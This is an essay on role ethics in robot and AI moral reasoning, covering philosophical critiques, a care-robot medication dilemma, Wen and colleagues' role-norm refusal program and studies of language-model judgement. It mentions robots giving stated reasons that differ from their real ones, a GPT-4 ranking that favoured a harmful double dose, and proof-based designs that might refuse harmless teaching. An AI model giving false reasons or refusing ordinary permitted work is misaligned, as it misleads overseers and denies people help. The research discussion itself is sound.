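Christine Swanton objects to treating roles as the final basis for ethics, whatever their origin. A role need not be a good one, and she thinks virtues are more fundamental. Another philosopher, Glen Pettigrove, gives the example of a felon. The role describes what felons have done, but nobody thinks a felon ought to keep committing crimes. Pettigrove calls such roles normatively thin and contrasts them with thick roles like engineer, which include standards for doing the job. Swanton would still ask whether those standards were good.

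Epictetus ranked the universal human role, with virtues such as rationality and trustworthiness, above all local ones. He thought people could discover their local roles from their abilities, their relations to others, their choices and signs from the gods, and then reason out what each role required. A robot's designers settle its abilities and tasks, so it has less to discover. But Zhu and colleagues ask whether robots should also have duties that apply whatever their job. Such duties would be a robot's counterpart to the universal role. In a program, they would probably be a short list of general norms that take priority over the role norms.

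### Roles that oppress people

Swanton's objection matters most where a whole community fills a role badly. The blog post *Role Ethics and Criticism* describes a "simple role ethics" on which parents should be like other parents and children like other children. If most parents in a society are bad, anyone who follows this advice will become worse. Ames and Rosemont don't hold this view. They judge how people fill their roles in terms such as growth, harmony and meaning, and the post asks where those terms come from.

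The author imagines Stan, who bullies his family, cheats on his wife, flatters his bosses and ignores his neighbours. Stan earns a good salary, so he considers himself a good father and husband. If someone told him that his relationships lacked growth and harmony, he could reply that he isn't interested in those things and only wants to be a good father. The author suspects that the real standard is the value of interdependence, and wonders whether a theory that relies on it is still a role ethics.

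One commenter compared the criticism of Stan to telling musicians to play with more energy, which asks for more of what is already in the music. Another learned to value interdependence through committee work at a university. These replies work for Stan, who lacks things a father could learn to want. They don't help if the role is harmful however well someone plays it.

A mother who bound her daughter's feet did what her community expected of a mother, and may have done it with great care. *All Together Now* treats this as a spurious duty and explains why by comparing role duties to laws. In a sufficiently just legal system, people have some obligation to obey each law without separate proof that it is necessary, unless the law is unjust. Role duties also bind people by default, but a supposed duty has no force if fulfilling it would typically violate overriding moral considerations.

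According to Zhu and colleagues, Kathleen Higgins worries that Ames idealizes the family. Strong pressure to conform to roles could oppress sexual minorities and others who fill their roles in unusual ways. Moreau's proposed test for such cases is that a genuine moral duty must be consistent with respecting everyone's life as equally valuable, including the life of the person it binds.

In many Indigenous cultures, women acquire the role of water-keeper at birth, with duties to keep the community's water pure and to bear and nurture its children. Moreau takes such roles seriously as sources of duty, but thinks that in many contexts an obligation to have children for the community would fail the test. She isn't sure how strict the test should be, because too lenient a test would allow duties that show too little respect for some people's lives, and too strict a test would rule out any duty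 that demands real sacrifice.

Some Confucians also have a standard above the role. *The Role Dilemma in Early Confucianism* discusses conflicts between humaneness and the demands of roles, and describes Confucians who put humaneness first as externalists about roles. Collins's *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* discusses a financial adviser who can pass her probation only by putting clients into high-risk investments. The title suggests that the role itself might oblige her to change what the firm demands of advisers. But someone then has to decide that protecting clients is essential to the role and the probation rule isn't.

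Robot designers already rely on standards from outside the roles they give robots. Zhu and colleagues replaced the classical Confucian relationships partly because some of them impose "sexist hierarchies", an objection that didn't come from those relationships. If a family expects the wife to obey her husband, a household robot that learned its roles from the family might read her messages out to him whenever he asked. Storing the expectation as a community norm instead wouldn't help if the neighbours shared it, as with the hospital ward whose staff all talked over confused patients.

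### Bell's limits and Ni's reply

Zhu and colleagues quote the political theorist Daniel A. Bell's distinction between a strong claim, that roles determine the content of our moral obligations, and a weak claim, that roles set constraints on what we ought to do. Ames holds the strong claim. Bell prefers the weak one because a role's duties change over time and one person's roles can conflict. He thinks people should fulfil their roles as long as this doesn't violate fundamental principles such as human rights.

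The weak claim would be fairly easy to program. A care robot's role would rule out certain acts, such as leaving its patient alone in the bath, and the robot would use general principles to choose among the rest. But roles seem to assign jobs as well as rule out acts. A father's role forbids him to neglect his daughter and also gives him jobs like collecting her from school. It's hard to see how a general principle would assign that job to him and not to the man next door.

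Peimin Ni, who defends Ames and Rosemont, thinks they have at least partly answered Bell. On his reading of Confucian role ethics, right and wrong emerge "through particular interactions within the context of the roles that relevant persons live". They aren't deduced from preset roles, as in the old doctrine of the "three obedience", under which a woman had to obey her father, then her husband, then her son. This also partly answers Higgins. If nobody has fixed in advance what a wife must do, nobody can use the role to condemn a wife who fills it differently. However, a bullying husband and a frightened wife also interact, and over the years they may settle into a routine that both accept. Ni needs some way to tell that their dealings have gone badly, and if he appeals to growth or harmony, he faces Stan's question again.

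If Ni's reply is right, a programmer can't take the obvious approach of implementing a table of roles and their duties. Instead, the robot would start with some default behaviour, keep a history of its dealings with each person, and adjust its behaviour according to how they respond. But the history alone doesn't show which responses are signs that it did well. If the robot judges by smiles, it will learn to please, which Confucius distrusted in a friend, and if it judges by a patient's blood pressure, it may learn to nag. If people corrected it instead, as in the hospital teaching game, it would end up with a set of weighted norms.

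A language model comes closer to what Ni describes. A designer could give it an account of the robot's history with a patient and ask what a good carer would do next, without supplying a table of duties. The developers would still have to decide whether its answers were good before using it with the patient. Experienced nurses could judge the answers case by case, without written rules. This would be an alternative to a list of norms, but the nurses' shared judgement would still be a community standard, and engineers would have no written rules against which to prove the robot's behaviour correct.

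### A patient refuses her medicine

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot caregiver whose patient refuses to take medication. They find it unclear whether the robot should put her wellbeing or her agency first, and conclude that it needs more fundamental principles than its role provides. The details matter, so suppose that the patient is eighty, lives at home and thinks clearly. She refuses her evening heart tablet because it makes her dizzy, and asks the robot not to tell anyone. In this example missing one dose is a small risk, while missing a week of them is a serious one. The role of carer plausibly gives the robot these duties:

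- protect her health;
- respect her decisions;
- carry out the doctor's instructions;
- keep her confidences;
- be honest with the nurse who supervises it.

Her health and the doctor's instructions are reasons to press her to take the tablet, while respect for her decision is a reason not to. Honesty with the nurse conflicts with keeping her secret. The role of carer doesn't determine which of these duties comes first. One carer might sit with her and keep coaxing, another might put the tablet away and ring the nurse, and both would recognisably be doing the job. Saying that a *good* carer would know which duty came first supports Swanton's point, because the ranking then comes from the idea of "good" and not from the role. The Andersons' reminder robot also got its ranking from ethicists and not from its role.

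Korsgaard allows an agent to give up a role when duties conflict, but that doesn't help here because both duties come from the robot's role as the woman's carer. If it gave up that role, it would neither protect her health nor respect her wishes. Giving up a role could help if the conflict were between two roles. For example, a robot that was both the woman's companion and her daughter's informant could stop being the informant.

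The philosophers' general views suggest different ways to decide. The decisions in the table are reconstructions, since they depend on details of this invented case.

| View | What settles the matter | Probable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Korsgaard | Whether the policy passes Kant's test | Accept the refusal, never trick her, and tell her openly if the nurse has to know |
| Dare | The rules that the care agency attached to the role | Report to the nurse if the agency requires it, whatever the patient prefers |
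| Swanton | What a kind and honest carer would do | Ask about the dizziness and try to persuade her to let it call the nurse |
| Epictetus | The duties of any rational being, then those of a carer | Be truthful with her and the nurse, then do what a carer should |
| Bell | The role rules out some options, and outside principles choose among the rest | Neither abandon her nor force her, and let her right to refuse decide |
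| Ni | This patient's dealings with this robot | Wait an hour if she often changes her mind, but call the nurse if she has never refused before |

Several of these routes could end in an open conversation with the patient and a call to the nurse, and a designer could reasonably program that response without settling the theoretical question. The views differ if the agency is at fault. Suppose it instructs its robots to hide refused tablets in patients' food because this reduces hospital admissions. Dare holds that institutional design fixes the duties of a professional role, and that such a role may permit acts which ordinary morality forbids. Russell explains that, on Dare's approach, ordinary moral reasons can make a role's rules legitimate, but the rules then determine what its holder should do. Dare could therefore reject the agency's instruction as illegitimate, but only by appealing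 to something outside the role, whereas Korsgaard, Swanton and Bell could reject it directly.

Russell's own view is that a role filters out some considerations and lets others through, which helps with the separate question of who should decide. In 2007 Linda Keen, the head of Canada's nuclear safety regulator, kept a reactor at Chalk River shut because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The reactor produced medical isotopes for scans and cancer treatment around the world, and hospitals began to run short. Keen put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times the risk that international standards allow. She refused to weigh the shortage against that risk because her job covered only nuclear safety, and Parliament overruled her. Russell thinks Keen and Parliament both acted rightly. Reopening the reactor may have been better on balance, but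 making that comparison was Parliament's job.

A care robot that worked this way could ignore considerations outside its role, such as the agency's admission figures. It could also leave the choice between the woman's health and her freedom to the nurse, and only report the refusal, answer her questions and watch for symptoms. The designer would then not have to rank duties that the role leaves unranked. But this depends on the nurse being available. Russell allows that he might judge Keen differently if the lawmakers had been unable to react quickly. The care robot that couldn't reach its supervisor while its patient was in pain likewise had nobody who could respond in time. It has to weigh the patient's pain against the missing permission on its own, using a ranking or set of weights that the role of carer doesn't contain.

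## Joining norms and roles in one robot architecture

A designer can give a robot both norms and roles without first deciding which is based on the other. Wen proposed a hybrid model that kept the four components of moral competence listed by Malle and Scheutz and added roles to each. A year later, she and two colleagues described a program that implements part of the proposal. The program can trace a refusal to a particular relationship, but it checks only for prohibitions and never weighs one duty against another.

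### Adding roles to the four components

The first component of moral competence in Malle and Scheutz's account is a store of norms, with the language to talk about them. Wen proposed adding the record of roles and relationships that Williams and colleagues had called for, and using it to judge how benevolent an action is. A tutoring robot with only general norms might have a rule that nobody should reveal exam answers. In the hybrid model, it would also have a record that Jesse is its student, and that explaining a method helps a student more than giving the result. Wen left open whether the measure of benevolence would consist of norms.

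The robot would use this record to judge what other people do, what they ask it to do, and its own options when it makes a decision. For example, it could judge an invigilator who whispers an answer across an exam room more harshly than a student who does the same, because keeping the exam fair is the invigilator's job. Wen planned to add this ability to DIARC.

The robot could cite a role as its reason when it spoke. Wen expected such language to be especially good at prompting people to reflect on their own conduct, and she and her colleagues had begun to test this. The proposal was only three pages long, and much of it described software she had yet to write.

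### Roles and polite requests

Wen also wanted robots to use roles for purposes other than moral reasoning, such as interpreting requests. A waiter understands that a customer who asks "Could I have some water?" wants him to bring a glass, not to say whether it is possible. Philosophers of language call this an indirect speech act, because its literal meaning differs from what the speaker intends.

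Wen, Siddiqui and Williams (2020), in *Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Learning of Indirect Speech Act Comprehension Norms*, had already represented such conventions as rules with uncertainty intervals. In their example, a customer tells a waiter, "I could use some water". The rule that the speaker wants the hearer to fetch water then has an interval of [0.9, 1.0], so a robot waiter can be nearly sure what to do. When one person says the same thing to another while they exercise at a gym, the rule has an interval of [0.35, 0.65], and the speaker may only be remarking on their thirst.

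Those numbers were examples, but the researchers also learned some intervals from experiments. First, 163 people wrote down what a speaker might mean by sentences such as "Can you get some noodles?", giving 25 different meanings. Then 37 people on a college campus imagined that they were or weren't working as a waiter, either in a restaurant or at a friend's house, and picked the likely meanings of five sentences. The researchers fed these choices into Sarathy and colleagues' norm-learning algorithm. When people imagined being waiters, 84% of them took "Can you get some noodles?" as a request to get the speaker noodles, and the algorithm gave this reading an interval of [0.57, 0.84].

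The results are weak evidence that a robot needs roles to understand requests. The researchers kept only the rules whose intervals had a midpoint above 0.81, and all six of these gave the same meaning, that the speaker wants the hearer to get the noodles. Only one applied specifically to waiters, and another specifically to people who weren't waiters. A sentence like "Will you get me some noodles?" is probably clear to any hearer. A better test would use sentences whose meaning depends on the hearer's job, as the meaning of "I could use some water" seems to.

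Adding roles to the rules also divides the evidence, leaving less for each rule. The algorithm had 74 sets of answers for a rule that ignored the context, about 37 for a rule that mentioned only the hearer's role, and about 18 for a rule that mentioned both the role and the place. Fewer answers make the intervals wider. A robot that distinguishes many roles will therefore have less certain rules for each one, unless it gets a lot more data.

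### The argument from pluralism

In their 2022 paper, Wen and colleagues defend the hybrid approach as a form of ethical pluralism. They argue that robots will work in many cultures and that designers should make room for moral traditions that robotics has neglected. They also think designers should go beyond considering each tradition separately and have a single robot use several ethical theories together.

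Cultural differences don't quite justify putting both theories in one robot. If people in Seoul and Denver have different moral traditions, a manufacturer could give each city's robots their own norms and roles. A better argument is that each theory covers cases the other misses, as the examples of the stranger's wallet and Alex's meeting showed. This argument holds even within a single culture. But a robot with two theories needs a way to decide between them when they conflict, and pluralism doesn't provide one.

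Wen and colleagues list three things that role ethics adds to a norm-based design. Robots should meet their role obligations and be able to talk about them, they should help other people cultivate themselves, and their designers should pay attention to conflicts between moral norms and social ones such as politeness. The 2022 program deals mainly with role obligations. It can represent what a teacher must not do to a student, but not whether the student is learning anything or becoming more honest.

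The paper also warns that automated moral reasoning may represent only the values of people in power. Adding roles doesn't remove this danger, because the researchers chose the program's role norms themselves, as examples, and a company that sold such a robot would probably write its own. To include people whom robotics has neglected, designers would have to ask them which roles they recognise and what they expect of each.

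### How the program represents people and norms

The program keeps its knowledge of relationships in a graph. Each point in the graph is a moral actor known to the robot, including the robot itself, and each line between two points is a relationship. A line can carry several pairs of roles, so a robot could be both teacher and friend to the same person. Facts about the current situation go into a knowledge base, and the role norms go into a separate norm base. Each role norm has this form:

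C ∧ Rel(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ, Roleᵢ, Roleⱼ) ⇒ D Act(*a*, *γ*)

C is the context, Rel is the relationship, and D is the deontic operator. In the act, *a* is the actor, either *a*ᵢ or *a*ⱼ, and *γ* is what the actor does.

Somebody has to enter the relationships or give the robot a way to infer them. In 2020, Williams and colleagues had suggested inference rules, such as that if one person teaches a course and another is enrolled in it, the first is the second's teacher. With a rule like that, a school robot could work out who its students are from the timetable and drop the relationship when the course ends.

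When someone asks the robot to do something, the algorithm searches the norm base and returns every norm that passes four tests:

1. Its deontic operator is F, for forbidden.
2. Its act matches the one that the robot is considering.
3. Its context holds, according to the knowledge base.
4. Its relationship holds, according to the knowledge base.

### Jesse's exam

Wen and colleagues use the example of Jesse, a student who is sitting an exam with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, as the teacher. Jesse asks the robot for the answer to question 7. The program has stored:

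- a fact: taking_exam(Jesse)
- a relationship: Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student)
- a norm: taking_exam(*a*ⱼ) ∧ Rel(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ, Teacher, Student) ⇒ F Act(*a*ᵢ, give_answer(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ))

The program represents the request as Act(Nao, give_answer(Nao, Jesse)). The norm passes the first test because its operator is F. Its act matches the request if *a*ᵢ is Nao and *a*ⱼ is Jesse. With those names filled in, the context becomes taking_exam(Jesse) and the relationship becomes Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student). The program finds both among its stored facts. The algorithm returns this one norm, and Nao refuses.

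The program can then build four kinds of explanation from the norm.

| Explanation | Parts of the norm it mentions | What Nao tells Jesse, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The act | It can't give the answer |
| Contextual | The act and the context | It can't, because Jesse is taking an exam |
| Role | The act and the relationship | It can't, because Jesse is its student and good teachers don't give students answers |
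| Contextual role | All three | It can't, because Jesse is its student and good teachers don't give students answers during an exam |

The researchers wrote the norms in SWI-Prolog, an implementation of the logic programming language Prolog, and used templates to turn the results into sentences. They made cosmetic changes to a few sentences before 120 people evaluated the explanations.

Only the contextual role explanation includes everything in the stored norm. The role explanation implies that good teachers never give students answers, although they often do in ordinary lessons. So an explanation can come directly from the robot's reasoning and still mislead the listener by leaving out a condition.

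### Changing the facts

If somebody deletes the fact that Jesse is taking the exam once it is over, the norm no longer passes the third test, and the algorithm returns an empty set. Nao has found no prohibition, so it is free to go through question 7 with Jesse, as a teacher normally would after an exam.

The algorithm would return the same empty set if the exam were still going on and nobody had told the robot, because it treats a missing fact as false. The method of Bringsjord and colleagues would be safer here, since it lets a robot act only if the robot can prove that the act is permissible. But that robot would need proof for harmless acts too, and might refuse to explain question 7 in an ordinary lesson because nobody had written down that teachers may do this.

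Now suppose that the exam is on again and Nao is also Jesse's friend. The following norm is an invented addition to the example:

needs_help(*a*ⱼ) ∧ Rel(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ, Friend, Friend) ⇒ O Act(*a*ᵢ, give_answer(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ))

If Jesse needs help, Nao's role as a friend requires it to give the answer, but its role as a teacher forbids this. The algorithm doesn't detect the conflict. The friendship norm fails the first test because its operator is O, not F, so the algorithm returns only the teacher's norm and Nao refuses. Most people would agree with the refusal, but the algorithm didn't reach it by weighing friendship against teaching.

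The algorithm would do the same even when the prohibition mattered much less than the duty. For example, a norm might forbid a teacher to pass a student anything during an exam, and a student might have an asthma attack and be unable to reach the inhaler in her bag. Even if another norm obliged the teacher to help, the algorithm would find only the prohibition. A designer could add weights to the role norms and compare them as Kasenberg and Scheutz do, but somebody would still have to decide how much a duty of friendship should count against a duty of teaching.

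If the exam is over but the friendship norm still applies, the algorithm returns an empty set, so it can't distinguish an act the robot may do from one it ought to do.

An act can also break several norms at once. Wen and colleagues describe a robot that refuses to steal something, saying that it would have to travel noisily during quiet hours. A listener might infer that the theft would be fine at another time. The algorithm returns all the prohibitions it finds but doesn't rank them. The researchers suggest that the priorities other systems use to settle conflicts between norms could also help a robot choose which norm to mention.

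The program checks only the requested act, not the steps the robot would take to carry it out. The researchers hoped to combine their role norms with the kind of planning Jackson and colleagues had developed, which can find violations at any point in a plan.

### When the robot is unsure of a role

In the 2022 program, a relationship is either in the knowledge base or not. Williams and colleagues had allowed for uncertainty in their 2020 notation, which attaches an interval to the relationship, the context, the action and the norm as a whole. They didn't work through a calculation, so the numbers below are invented. The example assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so the robot can multiply the intervals' lower ends together and their upper ends together.

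During an exam, a woman walking between the desks asks Nao for the answer to question 7. She could be a student or a teaching assistant. The norm is that a teacher mustn't give a student answers while an exam is under way, and Nao has these intervals:

- She is its student: [0.60, 0.90]
- An exam is under way: [0.95, 1.00]
- The norm is in force: [0.90, 1.00]

The interval for the norm applying to her runs from 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.51 to 0.90 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 0.90. If Nao had identified her as a student with certainty, the interval would be [0.86, 1.00]. If Nao had no information about who she was, the interval would be [0, 1].

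The 2022 program would have to either record her as a student and refuse, or leave out the relationship and find no prohibition. With intervals, the robot can detect that it has too little information and ask her who she is. It still needs a policy for when it can't find out. Giving a student an answer could ruin the exam, while refusing a teaching assistant causes only a short delay, so a sensible designer would program Nao to refuse unless the upper end of the interval was low. In an emergency, when refusing could lead to a death, the same interval might justify the opposite policy.

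### Three ways to combine norms and roles

The 2022 program uses roles as conditions on norms. Everything is in one format, and an engineer can see which relationship led to a refusal. But a duty ends when the relationship it depends on ends, so the tutoring robot that a school moved to the canteen would give students the answers.

Another design uses roles to determine which tasks the robot takes on and general norms to limit what it does. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a series of such tests by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz. Before adopting a goal, the robot considers whether it knows how to achieve it, is physically able to, and can do so right now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing so would violate a normative principle. If a window repairer asks a ward robot for a patient's chart, the request fails the role test because the robot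 has no obligation to hand charts to repairers. If the patient's doctor tells the robot to alter the chart to hide a mistake, the request might pass the role test but would fail the test of normative principles.

This design handles the canteen case well. A canteen assistant has no duty to answer exam questions, and a general norm against helping people cheat would apply wherever the robot worked. However, general norms often need exceptions for particular roles. A norm against disclosing medical records would prevent the robot from giving the chart to the doctor unless the designer added an exception for doctors, which would again make a role a condition on a norm. In practice, a robot would probably need both designs.

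The order of the tests also matters if the robot reports only the first test that a request fails. Suppose a visitor tells it to take somebody's wallet. A robot that checks roles first may answer that it doesn't take orders from visitors, which suggests that it would steal the wallet if its supervisor asked. It would be better to run all the tests and report the most serious failure.

The remaining option is to use roles only in speech. The robot decides by general norms, but its designers have it talk about teachers, friends and teammates because they think people respond better to such reasons. This is the easiest design to build, since only the robot's wording changes, and a manufacturer could add it to an existing robot. Williams and colleagues recognised that designers who chose this option might have to trade effectiveness for transparency.

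The loss of transparency matters in practice because people use a robot's reasons to predict what it will do. If a robot refuses to help with an exam, saying "a good teacher wouldn't", a student may expect it to help once it is no longer his teacher. That prediction would be right for the 2022 program but wrong for a robot that decided by a general norm against cheating. An engineer investigating a complaint could also waste days looking for a role norm that didn't exist.

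The table compares the three designs, on the assumption that the second and third include a general norm against helping people cheat.

| Design | Student asks during the exam | Student asks after the robot moves to the canteen | Whether a role is the real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles as conditions on norms | Refuses | Finds no prohibition | Yes, along with the context |
| Norms as limits on roles | Refuses | Refuses | Only if the request failed the role test |
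| Roles for speech only | Refuses | Refuses | No |

### Systems since 2022

Wen's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Context-sensitive representations, reasoning, and communication for morally and socially competent robots*, combined the role norms, the reasoning and the explanations in one model of robot cognition. It also included the work on polite requests and showed how a robot could choose how specific a norm should be based on the strength of its evidence. For example, a robot that had seen only a few waiters could rely on a rule for everybody until it had seen more.

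The dissertation adds a simple mathematical model of proportionality, meaning how a robot should balance moral and social considerations when it responds to a violation. The 2022 program needs something like this because it can't represent that helping someone cheat is worse than overstepping one's rank. Its norm forbidding a subordinate to give orders to a supervisor in the workplace has the same operator, F, as its norm about exam answers. Wen presented her model as a way to start a discussion about how complicated proportionality is, not as a finished solution.

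She then tried a language model in place of the norm base. Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, gave GPT-4 eight scenarios in which someone tells a robot to do something improper, such as changing a teammate's score or knocking over a monitor. Each scenario described the robot's role and offered five replies: agreement, a plain refusal, and refusals that mentioned the context, the role or both. GPT-4 ranked the replies by how appropriate they were. Although it was given no list of norms, it put a refusal first in all eight scenarios and never ranked agreement higher than fourth.

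This was an easy test, since every request was improper and a model that always refused would have got a perfect score. One of GPT-4's rankings was also alarming. A pharmacist asks a robot to help dispense medicine that the robot has already dispensed to the patient. GPT-4's first choice was to refuse because the patient had already had the medicine. But it ranked agreeing to the request above a refusal whose stated reason was that good teammates don't help each other dispense medicine. Even with such a silly reason, refusing is much safer than giving a patient a double dose.

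GPT-4's preferred reply included the robot's role in seven of the eight scenarios. When human participants wrote their own refusals, they mentioned the context far more often than the role. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model tended to include all the available information and may have been poor at identifying which parts mattered.

The more recent *RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pictures, using a collection of over 2,000 scenes from a robot's point of view. The project is based mainly at Tongji University in Shanghai, outside the Colorado network. The robots have jobs such as pharmacy assistant or home carer, and the models judge whether a proposed action would be proper. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored about 74 out of 100 on a measure that gives proper and improper actions equal weight, while people scored about 90.

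Some of GPT-5.5's mistakes were about what someone good at the job would do. When children reached for dangerous drugs in a pharmacy, the model approved of the robot going over and giving a loud command, but the human annotators thought this was too harsh. When a couple fell silent after a quarrel in a counselling room, the model thought the robot should keep still, but the annotators thought it should offer them water or tissues. A prohibition wouldn't have prevented the second mistake, because it was a failure to act. The annotators all had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and the researchers acknowledge that people from other cultures might have judged the scenes differently.

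Fang and colleagues also built a collection of documents about social norms, and software added the relevant one to the model's instructions for each scene. This raised the score of Doubao, a cheaper model, from 60 to 69, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 72. The strongest models had probably already learned most of what the documents contained and made their mistakes in applying it to the scene. If so, adding a longer list of role norms to their instructions wouldn't help much either.

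*LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for everyday encounters with robots, tests roles more directly. A robot has to change what it discloses and does according to who is asking, but the benchmark doesn't grade how formally the robot addresses each person. The robot must also give only reasons that its evidence supports, such as admitting that it can't fetch a blanket from upstairs because it can't climb stairs. A robot that decided for one reason and gave another would violate the spirit of that requirement, but a benchmark based only on the robot's behaviour might not detect this.

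### The complaint about imitation

In 2020, Williams and colleagues called the disregard for truth they saw in language models "fabrication by imitation". They could accept it in a restaurant's chatbot, where a wrong answer might only annoy a customer, but not in most robots, which work in places where errors can hurt people.

The complaint no longer accurately describes what the models can do. GPT-2 could hardly have picked out the improper requests in Wen's scenarios, but by 2026 the best models agreed with human judgement in most of the scenes that Fang and colleagues showed them. Tom Williams himself has since found a limited use for language models. Wen and colleagues report that he and other researchers proposed treating them as "Scarecrows", temporary stand-ins that let engineers test a complete robot until they can replace the model with something better understood.

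The complaint still applies to the reasons language models give. Training a model on people's feedback doesn't answer it, because the 2020 paper already counted text written to earn a reward as fabrication. An engineer can trace the 2022 program's refusal to a norm and two stored facts, but a language model that cites the teacher's role or a written rule may have refused for some other reason.

If a language model filled in the relationship graph and the robot made its decisions by applying role norms, the cause of a refusal could be traced, but the model could still assign people the wrong roles. For example, it might record a woman on a ward as a nurse because most women beside hospital beds in its training data were nurses. If she was a visitor, the program would correctly apply the norms for nurses, but to the wrong person, and might show her a patient's chart. A hospital could reduce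 this risk by taking roles from its staff register and using the model only to interpret requests.

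## Whether talk of norms or of roles changes what people do

A designer might make a robot talk about roles because they expect people to respond better to this than to talk of norms. Ruchen Wen, Boyoung Kim and their colleagues have tested that prediction in experiments involving refusals to help a cheater, a dull counting task, a game that rewards lying and an appeal for charity.

In *Comparing Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, Wen, Kim and colleagues (2021) expected norm language to have more effect at first, and role language to have more effect in the long run, after time and practice. They argued that norm language names the rule the listener is breaking and carries a threat of sanction, so the listener should react immediately. Role language leaves the rule unstated. Someone who hears that a good classmate wouldn't help has to work out why not, and may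 start thinking about what classmates owe one another.

The two kinds of language may not differ in this way. A worker told that a good employee would stay late may well take this as a threat to her job, and a student told that cheating is wrong may ask himself why. The prediction needs evidence for both the quick effect and the slow one.

### Refusing to help a student cheat

In *Towards A Role Ethics Approach to Command Rejection* (2019), Wen, Jackson and colleagues showed 128 people in the United States a series of three videos in which a robot instructor turns down a request to help with cheating. Each person heard one of six replies: a question, a refusal or a rebuke, each worded in terms of either norms or roles. When refusing, for example, the robot said either that cheating is wrong or that a good instructor wouldn't do that.

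After each video, participants rated how likeable and trustworthy the robot was. They also answered six questions from a mindfulness scale, which measures how aware people are of their thoughts and feelings at that moment. The researchers used this scale to test their prediction that role language would make people reflect more.

Both kinds of language raised mindfulness, but norm language raised it more, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues had predicted. Their other planned predictions were better supported. Trust in the robot rose about equally with either kind of language, and both made the request seem less acceptable by about the same amount. Participants thought the robot was better at its job when it used role language, though the study had no control group. Wen and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

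They offer two explanations for the result on mindfulness. Americans may find it easier to follow a robot that talks about rules because they know that kind of ethics better. Or the scale may have picked up strong feelings instead of reflection, which would fit the idea that norm language provokes a quick emotional reaction. The second explanation is plausible, but it would mean the study didn't measure mindfulness.

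Another difficulty is that the role in these replies belonged to the robot. In the role version of the rebuke, the robot complained that the student was trying to make it a bad instructor. A listener could think hard about that without considering what *students* ought to do. The participants also watched someone else make the request, so the study couldn't test whether either reply made anyone more honest.

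### Counting articles for a robot

The next experiments measured behaviour and are reported in full by Wen, Kim and colleagues in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms* (2023). They recruited 367 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They excluded 51 people for failing an attention check, rushing or giving wildly wrong answers, leaving 316.

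The job was to count every "a", "an" and "the" in two passages from an 1847 book about trades, one on hatters and one on coopers. A Nao robot ran the study by video. Between the two passages, each participant heard one of three messages:

- In the control message, the robot thanked them and asked them to continue.
- In the norm message, it added that they were "obligated to provide high quality data" if they accepted payment, and so should find all the articles.
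- In the role message, it added that they were paid research participants, that a good one helps researchers by providing high-quality data, and that finding all the articles was therefore their responsibility.

The researchers also wanted to know whether the messages changed people's beliefs. They used a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behaviour, which explains what people do by their intentions, their attitudes, what they think others expect, and how much control they feel they have. But questions about doing a paid job well might themselves make people work harder. To check for this, the researchers ran four experiments with the questionnaire in different places:

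1. Questionnaire, first passage, message, questionnaire, second passage (55 people).
2. Questionnaire, first passage, message, second passage, questionnaire (48 people).
3. First passage, message, second passage, questionnaire (108 people).
4. First passage, message, questionnaire, second passage (105 people).

The five planned hypotheses were that both messages would make people more accurate (H1), make them spend longer on the task (H2), improve their attitude to working attentively (H3), strengthen their sense that others expect them to work attentively (H4) and strengthen their intention to do so (H5). The norm message was expected to have a larger effect than the role message in each case, because the contact was brief.

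The results are Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the messages had an effect with how probable they are if they had none. A factor of 5 means the data are five times as probable if there is an effect, and a factor of 0.2 means they are five times as probable if there isn't. Wen and colleagues treat factors between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

| Change measured | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
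|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (H1) | 0.485 | 0.303 | 0.110 | 15.138 |
| Time on task (H2) | 0.806 | 0.541 | 0.195 | 0.089 |
| Direct attitude (H3) | 0.478 | 3.081 | not tested | not tested |
| Indirect attitude (H3) | 0.770 | 0.194 | not tested | not tested |
| Expectations of others (H4) | 0.241 | 0.311 | not tested | not tested |
| Intention (H5) | 0.289 | 0.366 | not tested | not tested |

Direct attitude is how good and pleasant people say it is to do their best at a paid job. Indirect attitude combines the results they expect from doing their best with how much they value those results.

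Eight of the sixteen factors are evidence against an effect, six are inconclusive and two are evidence for one. None favours the norm message. Experiment 3 is the best test of the part of the prediction about quick effects, because people went straight from the robot's message to the second passage and it had the most participants. Its accuracy data were about nine times as probable if the messages made no difference as if they did.

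The exception is accuracy in Experiment 4, where people filled in the questionnaire between the message and the second passage. Those who received the role message made on average 4.34 fewer errors on the second passage than on the first. The other two groups hardly changed (0.35 more errors in the control group and 0.61 more after the norm message). The evidence that the role message improved accuracy more than the norm message was moderate, with a factor of 7.774.

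Wen and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire gave people a chance to reflect on the role the robot had just mentioned. This explanation, which they proposed after seeing the results, fits the Confucian view of moral cultivation, but they also raise a simpler one, that the questionnaire and the role message may have reinforced each other. The role message had just called people paid participants, and the questionnaire kept repeating the phrase "a job I am paid to do".

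Experiment 1 also had the questionnaire between the message and the second passage, but its participants showed no such improvement. Wen and colleagues reply that those participants had already answered the questionnaire before the first passage, so they may have been working carefully from the start. That could be right, and Experiment 1 was also only half as large. But if people improved because they paid more attention, it is a little odd that the role group in Experiment 4 spent no longer on the second passage than the others did.

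Only the role message includes the point that good data helps researchers, and people may have responded to that instead of to the role.

The other positive result is weaker. In Experiment 2, people's direct attitude reportedly improved after the role message and worsened in the other two groups. But the averages in the manuscript's appendix show a fall of 3.08 for the role group in Experiment 2, and the pattern described in the text appears under Experiment 1. Somebody may have swapped the two experiments' figures. Either way, with about 16 people in each group and a factor barely above 3, this result is weak evidence.

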